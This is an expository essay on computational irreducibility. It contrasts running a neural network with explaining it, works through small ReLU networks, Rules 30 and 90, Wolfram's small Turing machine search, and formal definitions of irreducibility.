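# Computational irreducibility and the difference between simulating a neural network and explaining it

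## What it means to run a network and what it means to explain it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers. Anyone who has the list can run the program on an input and see the output without knowing how the program works. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of what they do, although it has every number in them and runs them constantly.

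The term "computational irreducibility" comes from Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, who claims that the only way to learn how some processes turn out is to carry them out. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he applied the idea to neural networks and concluded that nobody should expect a "general narrative explanation" of what they do.

### Weights, layers and training

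A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called its bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves all others unchanged. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, layer by layer, with fixed weights. The arithmetic is school-level, but there is a lot of it. Wolfram, in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, put the number of adjustable values in ChatGPT at 175 billion.

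A training program sets these values automatically. It starts from random weights, runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times. For large models, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People write only the training procedure, which can be short. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while the trained network stores what it has learned in millions of weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not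 understand the mechanisms that training produces.

A language model is a network that takes a text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A single forward pass therefore yields only one token. To write a paragraph, a program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The program can pick the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities, as *AdaSD* (2025) describes. This procedure is called autoregressive generation, and it takes L sequential passes to generate a text of L tokens (*SDAR*, 2025).

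Whoever holds a network's weights can print any of them, stop a forward pass halfway, and read off every intermediate value exactly. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to brains. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the same contrast, noting that researchers can precisely measure, copy and manipulate a language model's internal operations. Lillicrap and Kording had such access in mind when they wrote of image-recognition networks that "we cannot say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog". Researchers have since worked out parts of the answer for some networks, but having complete data about a network was not enough to understand it.

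### A network small enough to follow by hand

The difference is easiest to see in a network that leaves nothing to the imagination. This one takes two numbers, a and b. A single unit subtracts b from a and applies ReLU. Meanwhile b passes straight on to the output, which adds the two results:

output = b + ReLU(a − b)

(Some designs do not let a number skip a layer. Two extra units then carry b across, because b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), a device that Myrisiotis (2026) uses in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*.) Two forward passes look like this:

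| Input (a, b) | a − b | ReLU(a − b) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| (7, 2) | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Both times the output is the larger of the two inputs, but that could be a coincidence. A network that returned a whenever a exceeded 6, and otherwise returned b, would have given the same two answers. Running more cases can test this. For whole numbers from 0 to 63, the network returns the larger number in all 64 × 64 = 4,096 forward passes, one for each pair.

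There is a quicker way, which starts from the formula:

- If a is at least as large as b, then a − b is not negative, ReLU leaves it alone, and the output is b + (a − b) = a.
- If a is smaller than b, then a − b is negative, ReLU turns it into 0, and the output is b.

These two lines replace the 4,096 runs and also cover fractions, negative numbers and numbers above 63, which the runs did not test. The network b + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(a − 63) agrees with the original on all 4,096 pairs, because its last term is 0 whenever a is at most 63. On the input (64, 0), however, it returns 65, while the original returns 64. Someone who reads the weights can tell the two networks apart in a minute, which is impossible from the table of results alone.

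Trying every case also soon becomes impractical. Six whole numbers from 0 to 63 give about 69 billion possible inputs. Myrisiotis studies a network for this task, finding the largest of six numbers, with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 17 and 41 units. Other researchers had already shown, with computer searches and exact machine checks, that two hidden layers suffice for up to twelve numbers. Myrisiotis also found his formula by computer search, but then proved it by hand. He places the six numbers at the corners of a hexagon, turns the hexagon until the largest sits at a fixed corner, and follows how the remaining terms cancel. In his words, "the search supplies the identity, and the proof explains why it holds". Someone can be certain that a network gives the right answer on every input and still want to know why it does.

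Short descriptions that cover many cases exist outside arithmetic too. Lillicrap and Kording mention tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, though three rules are enough to never lose. They know of no comparably compact way to evaluate a position in Go.

Networks built by hand to return a maximum are an easy case. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers (the design behind current language models) that had learned through training to pick the largest of several numbers, so nobody had chosen their weights.

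### Output, prediction, function and reason

People who say they know what a network does may mean any of four things, and the two-input network keeps them apart.

Someone who runs a network may be able to reproduce its output. For example, with inputs 7 and 2, carrying out the subtraction, the ReLU and the addition gives 7. A machine can do this without anyone understanding the computation.

A person may be able to predict a network's output without carrying out its computation. If the network returns the larger of two numbers, they can look at 7 and 2 and predict 7 without doing the subtraction or applying the ReLU that the network uses. They may have learned what the network does by watching it for an afternoon, without ever seeing its weights.

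They may be able to describe the network's function, which is to return the larger of two numbers. This description covers all inputs at once but leaves out how the network computes the answer.

Or they may be able to say why the network computes that function. The unit outputs the amount by which a exceeds b, or 0 if a is not larger. Adding that output to b therefore gives a when a is larger and b otherwise.

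Describing the function a network computes does not settle why it gives its output, because different networks can compute the same function. The larger of two numbers also equals half their sum plus half the distance between them. For 7 and 2, that is 4.5 + 2.5 = 7. A second network can use this formula, computing the distance with two units as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), and it matches the original on every pair of numbers. If the unit ReLU(a − b) is removed from each network, the original always returns b, so (7, 2) gives 2, while the second gives 4.5. No list of outputs from the intact networks would have revealed this difference. This matters in practice for trained networks because, as Wolfram observes, repeating the training with different random choices produces a different network for the same task.

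The same separation appears in a real language model. Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Knowing that the function is addition is enough to predict the output, 95, but not to tell how the model computes it. The researchers found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its exact last digit, which then combine. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic adds that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artefacts, so the two paths are a partial account of one small skill.

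Researchers can check such an account by removing parts of the network. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a simple case, using models trained with most weights forced to 0. The models had to close a piece of quoted text in the programming language Python, where the closing mark must match the opening one. A handful of units record which mark opened the text and copy it to the end. These units still did the task when the rest of the model was removed, and the model failed when their connections were removed.

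"Why" can also ask why training ended up with these weights rather than others. Lillicrap and Kording think this is the part of networks we understand best at present, since people wrote the training rules and can teach them. But an answer about training would leave open how the finished weights turn 7 and 2 into 7, which is the question a run might or might not answer. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals. Someone who just runs the network also gets the behaviour right, but doesn't meet this definition because they lack knowledge of the mechanisms.

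### Why simulating a network is unlike simulating the weather

A weather forecast also comes from a simulation. The forecasting program treats the atmosphere as a set of boxes, each with one temperature and one wind speed, and starts from patchy measurements. When the forecast fails, or when someone doubts that it explains a storm, it is reasonable to suspect the idealised model. Wolfram argues that there is never a "model-less model" of data. In his example of a cannon ball dropped from a tower, anyone who goes beyond a table of measured times has to assume some structure, such as a straight line.

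Simulating a network means carrying out the network's own computation, on any machine, to see what it outputs. The network is itself a computation, so the simulation doesn't have to idealise anything. A laptop that works out 2 + ReLU(7 − 2) is doing the same calculation that defines the network. If a run fails to explain the network, the reason cannot be that the simulation is inaccurate.

This needs two qualifications. First, if a language model picks its tokens at random, a faithful repeat has to use the same random draws. Second, computers round their numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the last digits of the result. That order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the machine handles together. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models under twelve set-ups that differed in chip type, number of chips and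 batch size, always picking the most probable token. In a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. In one example, the word "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% under one set-up and trailed it by 0.01 percentage points under another. When the chosen word changes like this, the text after it changes too.

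With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost vanished. The cause and the fix are both known, but users of ordinary systems cannot count on having the fix. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes prompts that give different texts when a machine processes them alone than when it processes them in a batch. An exact repeat therefore requires the same precision and order of operations as well as the same weights. Engineers who meet these requirements get a perfect copy of the run, but the copy is no easier to understand than the original.

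### Running time, cellular automata and two questions

Running time is the number of elementary operations in a computation, usually expressed as a function of input size. The two-input network needs about three operations: a subtraction, a comparison with 0 and an addition. For a language model, *Exploring the Power of Diffusion Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) multiplies the number of tokens by the number of operations in one forward pass, which it puts at roughly ten billion. A text of 500 tokens therefore takes about five trillion operations. A shortcut is a way of getting the same answer as a process with substantially less computation than the process itself uses.

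Wolfram's examples of processes without shortcuts are mostly cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change colour together, step by step, according to one fixed rule based only on neighbouring cells. If there are two colours and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of the cells on either side, there are eight possible patterns of three, so the whole rule fits in a table of eight entries. One such rule makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and white otherwise. Starting from a single black cell, the first step turns that cell white and the two beside it black. After the second step, the black cells are two places from the starting cell on either side. The straightforward way to find the thousandth row is to compute every row before it, and whether there is a faster way depends on the rule. A network's layers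 resemble these steps, but each unit in a network has its own weights, while all the cells of an automaton share one rule.

Two questions follow: does running a network explain what it does, and must every behaviour of a network have a shortcut? They should be treated separately, because a behaviour without a shortcut may still have an explanation. The two-line argument about the two-input network, for example, explains the network completely but hardly speeds up a single run, since picking the larger of two numbers takes one comparison and the network takes three operations. The argument does, however, make the other 4,095 runs unnecessary.

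## Wolfram's claim that some processes have no shortcut

Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without tracing every orbit, because a formula gives the position of two bodies at any date. Nobody has found a general formula for three bodies. Wolfram has suspected since the early 1980s that many systems, including three bodies, have no shortcut that would let us predict them with far less work than the systems themselves do. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), he writes that scientists had tended to expect such a shortcut for every system, given the right model and enough cleverness. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) credits him as the first to propose the idea that some systems have none.

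In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026), Wolfram claims only that no one can "systematically" find the results of an irreducible process without running every step, so a lucky guess or a trick that works for a handful of cases does not count as a shortcut.

Wolfram claims that irreducible processes exist, which a single proven example would establish. He also claims that they are common, even among very simple programs. Examples alone cannot establish that, so he relies on a general principle as well.

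### The principle of computational equivalence

The last chapter of Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science* (2002) is named after the Principle of Computational Equivalence and includes a section on computational irreducibility. According to the principle, almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple carry out equally sophisticated computations. *A Dissection of NKS* (2013) condenses the strong version to "Almost every computation is either trivial or universal". A universal system can carry out any computation a computer can, given suitable starting conditions.

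To predict a process faster than it runs, a predictor would have to be better at computing than the process is. If the principle holds, most complicated-looking processes have no such predictor, because a mathematician, a supercomputer and a row of cells following a fixed rule are all equally capable of computation. Predicting such a process therefore takes about as much work as running it, which is what Wolfram means by irreducibility.

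Wolfram himself points out a gap in this argument. A universal system can perform any computation given the right starting conditions, but that doesn't settle how it behaves from a particular start. Rule 110, an automaton that Cook proved universal, predictably leaves an all-white row white for ever. Universality also concerns what a system can compute, so it doesn't settle how fast the result can be found, which is what the claim about shortcuts is about. So the principle, itself a conjecture, makes irreducibility plausible for complicated-looking processes in general without proving it for any of them.

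### Two rules that start from one black cell

Since each of the eight patterns of three cells can lead to black or white, there are 2^8 = 256 rules of the simplest kind. Wolfram numbers them by listing the patterns from three black cells down to three white ones, writing 1 where the new cell is black and 0 where it is white, and reading the eight digits as a binary number. The rule that makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black gives 01011010, or 90. Rule 30 has the digits 00011110. Its new cell is

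left XOR (centre OR right),

where OR gives black if at least one of the two cells is black, and XOR gives black if exactly one of the two values is black. These are the first seven rows of both rules, with # for black:

```
row     Rule 90            Rule 30
 0      ......#......      ......#......
 1      .....#.#.....      .....###.....
 2      ....#...#....      ....##..#....
 3      ...#.#.#.#...      ...##.####...
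 4      ..#.......#..      ..##..#...#..
 5      .#.#.....#.#.      .##.####.###.
 6      #...#...#...#      ##..#....#..#
```

Rule 90 has a shortcut, even though it produces an intricate pattern of triangles inside triangles over hundreds of rows. A cell is black when exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black. Its colour therefore depends on how many routes lead to it from the starting cell, moving one place left or right in each row. The cell is black if that number is odd and white if it is even. A route of t steps that ends x places to the right of the start must contain (t + x)/2 steps to the right, so the number of such routes is the binomial coefficient "t choose (t + x)/2", the number of ways to pick that many steps out of t. If t + x is odd, no route reaches the cell and it is white.

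In row 6, two places to the right, (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and "6 choose 4" is 15, which is odd, so the cell is black, as the picture shows. In row 5, one place to the left, (5 − 1)/2 = 2, and "5 choose 2" is 10, which is even, so the cell is white, which also matches the picture.

A theorem by the mathematician Édouard Lucas shows whether "t choose k" is odd without calculating the binomial coefficient itself, which can be enormous for distant rows. When t and k are written in binary, the coefficient is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every position where k has a 1. In the first example, t is 110 and k is 100, so t has a 1 where k does and the coefficient is odd. In the second, t is 101 and k is 010, so t has a 0 where k has a 1 and the coefficient is even.

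Computing all rows up to row 1,000 takes about a million cell updates, while the formula compares ten pairs of binary digits. For row 1,000,000, the direct method takes about a trillion updates and the formula takes twenty comparisons. In general, reaching row t takes about t² operations with the direct method and about log t with the formula. Producing the whole row rather than one cell requires writing down every cell in it, but even this takes time proportional only to t, according to *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011).

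Nobody knows a comparable formula for Rule 30, though Wolfram shows that it differs only slightly from an easy rule. If 1 is black, 0 is white, and p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells, the new cell in Rule 30 is 0 when p + q + r + qr is even and 1 when it is odd. Without the product qr, this would be Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory. For instance, a simple formula gives the column next to the centre of Rule 150. Counting the starting row as row 1, the cell in row n is black when n, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros.

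A rule with a product term can still have a shortcut. In *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30*, Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz (2026) prove an exact formula for the pattern that Rule 22 grows from one black cell. Rule 22 makes a cell black if exactly one of the three cells above it is black. Written as a sum, it contains the product of all three cells. In every even-numbered row of the pattern, the black cells lie at least four places apart, so no three neighbouring cells contain more than one of them and the product is 0. The formula also gives the number of black cells in any row, such as 64 in row 1,000 and 192 in row 1,001. The corresponding results for Rule 30 are still open.

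So a complicated-looking picture or rule is poor evidence that there is no shortcut. In another of Wolfram's examples, a cellular automaton generates the powers of 3 (1, 3, 9, 27 and so on) in base 6, and their digits look disordered. But repeated squaring computes the nth power with about log n multiplications instead of n.

Failing to find a shortcut after a long search is also weak evidence that none exists. Wolfram recounts that until the 1990s, people assumed that finding the nth digit of π meant computing all the digits before it. In 1995, Simon Plouffe found a way to skip them. The work still grows at least in proportion to n, so his method isn't a shortcut like the one for Rule 90.

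### The Rule 30 prizes

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30, which consists of the starting cell and the cells directly below it. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, gives the prize as $10,000 per question. The column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white.

- Does the column ever start to repeat? It does not in the first billion steps.
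- Do black and white occur equally often in the long run? After a billion steps there were 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones.
- Does finding the nth cell take an amount of work at least proportional to n?

Wolfram says the third question is, in effect, whether this aspect of Rule 30 is computationally irreducible. The direct method updates about n² cells. He calls the question's threshold of n "somewhat arbitrary" and expects that known regularities in the pattern could reduce the work below n². A method that took n^1.5 operations would be a shortcut by most standards, but the answer to the third question could still be yes.

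Small savings are possible. In *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, Natal and Al-saadi (2024) speed up every one-dimensional cellular automaton by combining several steps into one larger rule, and they test this on Rule 30. A rule that jumps five steps depends on 11 cells, so its table has 2^11 = 2,048 entries instead of eight. Once the table is built, 200 jumps reach row 1,000. To reach row n, Natal and Al-saadi let the length of the jump grow with log n, which keeps the table manageable. If any saving counted as a shortcut, no one-dimensional automaton would be irreducible. Wolfram's claim therefore has to be about substantial savings, and he does say that there is no way to "significantly" reduce the work.

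One answer to the third question is easier to establish than the other. A single program that finds the nth cell in much less than n steps would settle the question. To show that no such program exists, someone has to rule out every possible program, and mathematicians have very few methods for that. Most of their lower bounds only show that a program must read its input, which here takes about log n steps. Wolfram "strongly" suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible. He has run many statistical tests on the column without finding a departure from randomness, and he also tried and failed to find a neural network that computes it with less work. For years his company's software used Rule 30 to generate random numbers. This evidence shows that any regularity in the column is hard to find.

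Mathematicians have made more progress on the first question. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both end up repeating, which leaves open whether a single column can. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, preprint, September 2026) rules out the simplest kind of repetition by showing that no column settles permanently on one colour when the pattern starts from a finite, non-zero number of black cells.

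The proof uses the fact that Rule 30 also works sideways. A cell, its right neighbour and the cell below it together determine the left neighbour. If the centre column stayed white for ever, the cells to its right would therefore determine all the cells to its left. Condrey shows that, unless the whole row is white, the left side would then have a black cell at every odd distance beyond a certain point. A pattern that starts with finitely many black cells never has infinitely many in any one row, so the column cannot stay white. The argument for a column that stays black is similar, and Condrey notes that Jen's earlier work already covered that case.

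The same reasoning fails for Rule 90, where the centre stays white for ever if the rule starts with two black cells, one on each side of a white centre. Condrey's proof therefore depends on something specific to Rule 30. Condrey leaves open even whether the column could end up alternating between two colours, and the proof gives no bound on the work needed to compute a centre cell's colour.

*Rule 30 Resolved* (2026), which its author published in March without review, claims a complete solution. Specialists would need to check it before it could count as one, and Condrey, writing six months later, still treats the first prize question as open.

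### Pockets of reducibility

Even if Rule 30 is irreducible, some of its features are easy to predict. Wolfram calls these pockets of reducibility. One is at the right-hand edge of the picture above, where the unbroken run of black cells has length 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1 in the first seven rows. Rowland (2006) proves in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* that this sequence has a nested structure but never becomes periodic. If the starting row is row 1, then in the first 64 rows the length depends only on how many zeros the row number ends with in binary: no zeros (every odd-numbered row) give 1, one gives 3, two give 4 and three give 6.

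There is more order along the diagonals. Each diagonal line of cells parallel to an edge of the pattern eventually repeats, and Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, gives formulas for some of those on the right. The eighth cell from the right-hand edge of row n is black exactly when this sum is odd:

"n + 10 choose 14" + "n + 1 choose 9" + "n choose 16"

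In row 8 the sum is 3,060 + 1 + 0, so the cell is black. The colours on this diagonal repeat every 32 rows, so the eighth cell from the edge is also black in row 1,000,008. Lucas' test on binary digits gives the same answer, and neither method requires computing the million rows in between.

This does not help with the centre column, although it resembles the shortcut for Rule 90. The centre cell of row 7 is the eighth cell from the right-hand edge, the centre cell of row 8 is the ninth, and so on, so each row needs the formula for a new diagonal. Nersissian proves that the periods grow without limit as the diagonals get deeper, and that the mth diagonal has a period of at least about m/2. A diagonal with a long period could still have a short formula, but someone has to find it, and Nersissian counts that work separately. If finding the formula takes as much work as running the automaton,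 it is not a shortcut, even if it is quick to evaluate.

The pattern is visibly more regular on the left. Wolfram marked where the diagonals on that side begin to repeat and found a boundary between order and disorder. Over the first 100,000 or so rows, this boundary moves left by about 0.252 cells per row on average, while the edge of the pattern moves left by one. The ordered region therefore covers roughly three quarters of the left half. If the boundary ever moved back across the centre, the centre column would become regular too, and Wolfram knows of no proof that this will never happen.

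It is therefore misleading to call a whole process irreducible without saying which question about it has no shortcut. In Rule 30, the colour of the eighth cell from the edge is easy to predict, but the colour of the centre cell seems not to be. Predictions can also concern broader features, such as the number of black cells in row n, which according to MathWorld stays very close to n. Coarse-graining, which replaces blocks of cells with single cells, is meant for predictions of this kind.

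### A search through every small Turing machine

Wolfram proposed a way around the shortage of lower bounds in *A New Kind of Science*. Nobody can check every possible program, so he suggested checking every very small one to see which is fastest. He returned to this approach in January 2026 with a much larger search.

The programs are Turing machines, a standard simple model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that sits on one cell at a time and is in one of a few states. A table specifies, for each combination of state and cell colour, what the head writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Wolfram writes a whole number on the tape in binary and starts the head at the right-hand end. The machine stops when the head moves further right than where it started, and the digits left on the tape are the result. A machine that stops on every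 input therefore computes a function from whole numbers to whole numbers.

With two colours, the numbers of possible machines are small enough to try them all:

| States | Machines | Different functions | Machines whose function no other machine of that size computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 189 | 105 |
| 3 | 2,985,984 | 18,429 | about 13,000 |

(The functions are those of machines that always stop. The last figure ignores a trivial twin that every three-state machine has.)

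The figures for three states are partly estimates, because nobody can be sure that a machine still running will never stop. One of the machines stops for every input up to 41 but runs forever on 42. Wolfram followed machines for up to 100 million steps and tried inputs up to 2 million.

A slow process can have an excellent shortcut. Machine number 378, which has two states, returns every number unchanged, but the number of steps it takes roughly doubles with each additional binary digit. On the input 127, it moves back and forth like a counter for 509 steps before returning 127. Another two-state machine does the same job in a single step, but watching machine 378 run would give no hint that its extra steps are unnecessary.

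For other functions the search found no faster machine. For eight of the functions that two-state machines compute, the fastest two-state machine takes about 2n² steps on an input of n digits. Among the three-state machines, some functions require a number of steps that grows exponentially. The most extreme is the function computed by machine 600720, which takes 315,391 steps on the input 34 and returns a number with 346 digits. Wolfram found formulas for inputs of some special forms, another pocket of reducibility, but there seems to be no formula for the great majority of inputs. Theoretical computer scientists rarely get real lower bounds, but these results are real lower bounds within each class, subject to the uncertainty about which machines stop.

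A lower bound for tiny machines need not hold for larger programs, as Wolfram's own data show. Machine 1342057 has three states and takes exponentially many steps, although what it computes is almost trivial: it adds to the input an amount that repeats with period 16. It and its twin are the only three-state machines that compute this function, so by Wolfram's test it is irreducible for machines of that size. Among the roughly 4.3 billion four-state machines, Wolfram found 2,220 that compute the same function. One of them takes at most 7 steps on long inputs, however long they get, so the exponential lower bound resulted from considering only three-state machines.

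For machine 600720, by contrast, Wolfram found 1,602 four-state machines that compute the same function, and all of them take practically as long. This is better evidence of irreducibility, but a machine with four states and two colours has only eight entries in its table. The formula for Rule 90 would not fit into a program that small, so a search at this scale could miss shortcuts of that kind.

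Treating machines that have no rival as irreducible is also a problem. The one-state machines in the table all pass this test because there are so few of them that no two compute the same function, yet Wolfram can write down a simple formula for each. A high share of machines without rivals may reflect the small size of the class more than the difficulty of the functions, which weakens his conclusion that irreducibility is "very common" among small Turing machines.

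Larger machines create the opposite problem. A machine with enough states can store the answers for any finite list of inputs and look them up. Wolfram acknowledges this. Any claim about the fastest program must therefore also limit the program's size or require it to handle infinitely many inputs. He expects that as machines grow, more and more functions will have no significantly faster method at any size, and he would call those functions "absolutely" irreducible. The search does not establish this. Wolfram relies on the principle of computational equivalence to extend his findings from three or four states to much larger machines, so the findings cannot serve as independent evidence for that principle.

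## What "no shortcut" means exactly and what has been proved

People who call a process irreducible may mean that no program, however long it runs, can answer a certain question about it for every starting state. Or they may mean that no program finds the result with substantially fewer operations than running the process takes, that extra processors would not help because the steps have to come one after another, or that the result has no description shorter than itself. These claims need different proofs, and a process can satisfy one without the others. For example, there seems to be no fast way to compute the centre column of Rule 30, but a few lines of code describe it completely.

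### Questions that no program answers in every case

A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is undecidable if no single program answers all of them correctly, even with unlimited time. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is undecidable. If someone had a program H that always answered correctly, they could write a program D that reads the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. If p stops, D runs for ever; otherwise, D stops. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist.

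Universal automata have undecidable questions too. Rule 110 never stops, so the question can't be whether it halts. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) repeats an example from Matthew Cook, who proved the rule universal. His example involves a glider, a small pattern that repeats as it moves along the row at constant speed. The question is whether a certain glider will ever appear, given the middle part of a starting row. Since a starting row can encode any Turing machine, no program answers this correctly for every row.

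Anyone can still find out what Rule 110 looks like after a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps. If the glider ever appears, running the automaton long enough will show that too. But no program can detect every case in which the glider never appears.

A single case cannot be undecidable either. For one starting row, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) concludes in *Setting the Demons Loose* that the halting problem rules out one algorithm that predicts every process from every input, but scientists can still have many algorithms that each work for a broad class of cases.

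By one way of counting, nearly all cases are predictable. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves that a fast program can settle the halting problem for a share of all n-state Turing machines that approaches 100% as n grows. Some of these machines clearly never stop because no entry in their table leads to a stop. A two-colour machine with n states has 2n entries, each leading to one of the n states or to a stop, so the share of such machines approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%. The main proof concerns a tape with an end on one side, and nearly every machine moves its head off that end before doing anything complicated. The result therefore reflects how simply most randomly chosen programs behave, and it need not hold for the programs that people write.

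*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set "almost decidable" if a program can settle membership for all but a negligible share of cases. Some undecidable sets are almost decidable.

Mathematicians have proved undecidability for Rule 110 and a few other automata. Wolfram's unproved principle of computational equivalence would extend this result to nearly all processes that look complicated.

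### A definition based on running time

Wolfram's claim is mainly about speed, and he never gave it an exact definition. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed one in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, and Zwirn revised it in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*.

An example from Tabatabaei Ghomi helps show what the definition has to compare. A bacterium and all its descendants divide in two once per generation, and three programs compute how many there are after 20 generations. The first adds a new bacterium for every bacterium present in each generation, which takes 1,048,575 additions. The second doubles the count 20 times. The third computes 2^20 by repeated squaring, with five multiplications. The first two programs compute the population at every generation, but the third skips most generations.

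Zwirn and Delahaye wanted an irreducible process to meet two conditions. No program should reach the nth state substantially faster than a step-by-step simulation does, and every program that reaches it should have to pass through the earlier states. The second condition rules out programs that take as long as the simulation but reach the answer by a completely different route. Requiring exactly the same states would be too strict, because a program could compute every row of an automaton with black and white swapped, then swap them back at the end, and still follow essentially the same route.

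Their definition therefore allows approximations:

1. Treat the process as a function f, where f(n) is the nth state. A step-by-step program writes down f(1), f(2) and so on, in order, until it reaches f(n).
2. Another program approximates a step-by-step program if it produces a series of intermediate results, in order, and one fixed conversion program can quickly turn the ith result into f(i).
3. If the fastest step-by-step program needs T(n) operations to reach state n, it spends T(n)/n on each state on average. "Quickly" means in a vanishing fraction of that time.
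4. The function is irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n approximates a step-by-step program.

The condition about speed then follows from the one about the route. We can turn any program that computes an irreducible function into a step-by-step program by pausing it each time it produces an intermediate result, converting that result into f(i) and writing it down. The new program takes hardly any longer than the original, so the original cannot be substantially faster than the best step-by-step program.

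In the revision, Zwirn relaxed the time limit for conversion to a constant multiple of T(n)/n, where T(n) is now the running time of the fastest program of any kind. He explains that a stricter limit fails for an automaton like Rule 30. Row n has about 2n cells, so one step of the simulation takes roughly 2n operations, and the conversion program needs about as many just to write the row down. The original limit allowed only a fraction of that number that shrinks to zero as n grows.

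Zwirn also distinguished between irreducible and strongly irreducible functions. A function is strongly irreducible if every program that computes it has to go through approximations of the earlier states for every n, and irreducible if this holds for infinitely many n. Suppose f is strongly irreducible, and g runs through the values of f at odd numbers and equals 1 at every even number. Half the values of g are trivial, so g cannot be strongly irreducible, but Zwirn wanted it to count as irreducible.

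The definition also helps with the question of whether irreducibility is a property of a process or only of how it is represented. In *Exploring Wolfram's Notion of Computational Irreducibility with a Two-Dimensional Cellular Automaton*, Reisinger, Martin and colleagues (2013) took two equivalent versions of a game and built a third, in which players seem able to work out the moves only step by step. Zwirn reports that they acknowledge a more telling test would be to start with one of Wolfram's irreducible automata, build an equivalent version and check it for a shortcut.

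One of Zwirn's theorems limits what such a test could find. If programs can convert the values of two functions into each other within the time limit, then either both functions are strongly irreducible or neither is. This is because, with a fast translation, one could translate the problem into the easy version, take the shortcut there and translate the answer back. Two equivalent versions can therefore differ in irreducibility only if translating between them takes longer than the limit allows. If it doesn't, the third version of the game only looks irreducible.

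Nobody has proved that any particular process meets the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye call this an open problem and suggest candidates, including Rule 30, Rule 110, 2^n written in base 10, and the nth prime number. The last two are poor choices. Repeated squaring computes 2^n without computing most of the smaller powers, as Zwirn later observed for 3^n, and mathematicians have long been able to count the primes up to a limit without listing them all.

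The revised paper has a candidate that seems stronger, based on the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton invented by John Conway. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. If we number all the possible starting patterns, we can define f(n) as how many of the first n still have live cells after n steps. Counting them seems to require running each one, but Zwirn has no proof that it does.

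### What theorems about running time prove

Both versions of the definition ignore constant factors, so a program that is twice or a hundred times as fast as the simulation does not count as a shortcut. If constant factors counted, practically every long computation would have a shortcut, because of the linear speed-up theorem. For any Turing machine that takes T(n) steps on an input of length n, and any small fraction ε, there is another machine that does the same job in εT(n) + n steps. It uses a larger set of symbols to pack many tape cells into one, so each step does the work of many.

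The number of steps also depends on the type of machine. A Turing machine with one tape needs about n² steps to check whether a word of n letters reads the same backwards, while a machine with two tapes needs about n. Zwirn and Delahaye estimate that a simple one-tape simulation of an automaton like Rule 30 takes about n³ steps to reach row n, and a two-tape simulation about n². A reduction from n³ to n² could therefore come entirely from the extra tape.

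Because the definition ignores constant factors, it only concerns long runs. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds some unnecessary work to the program that doubles the number of bacteria. The program that adds them one by one is then faster up to the tenth generation, but far slower later. Similarly, a process could be irreducible by Zwirn's definition and still be predictable for as long as anyone cares about.

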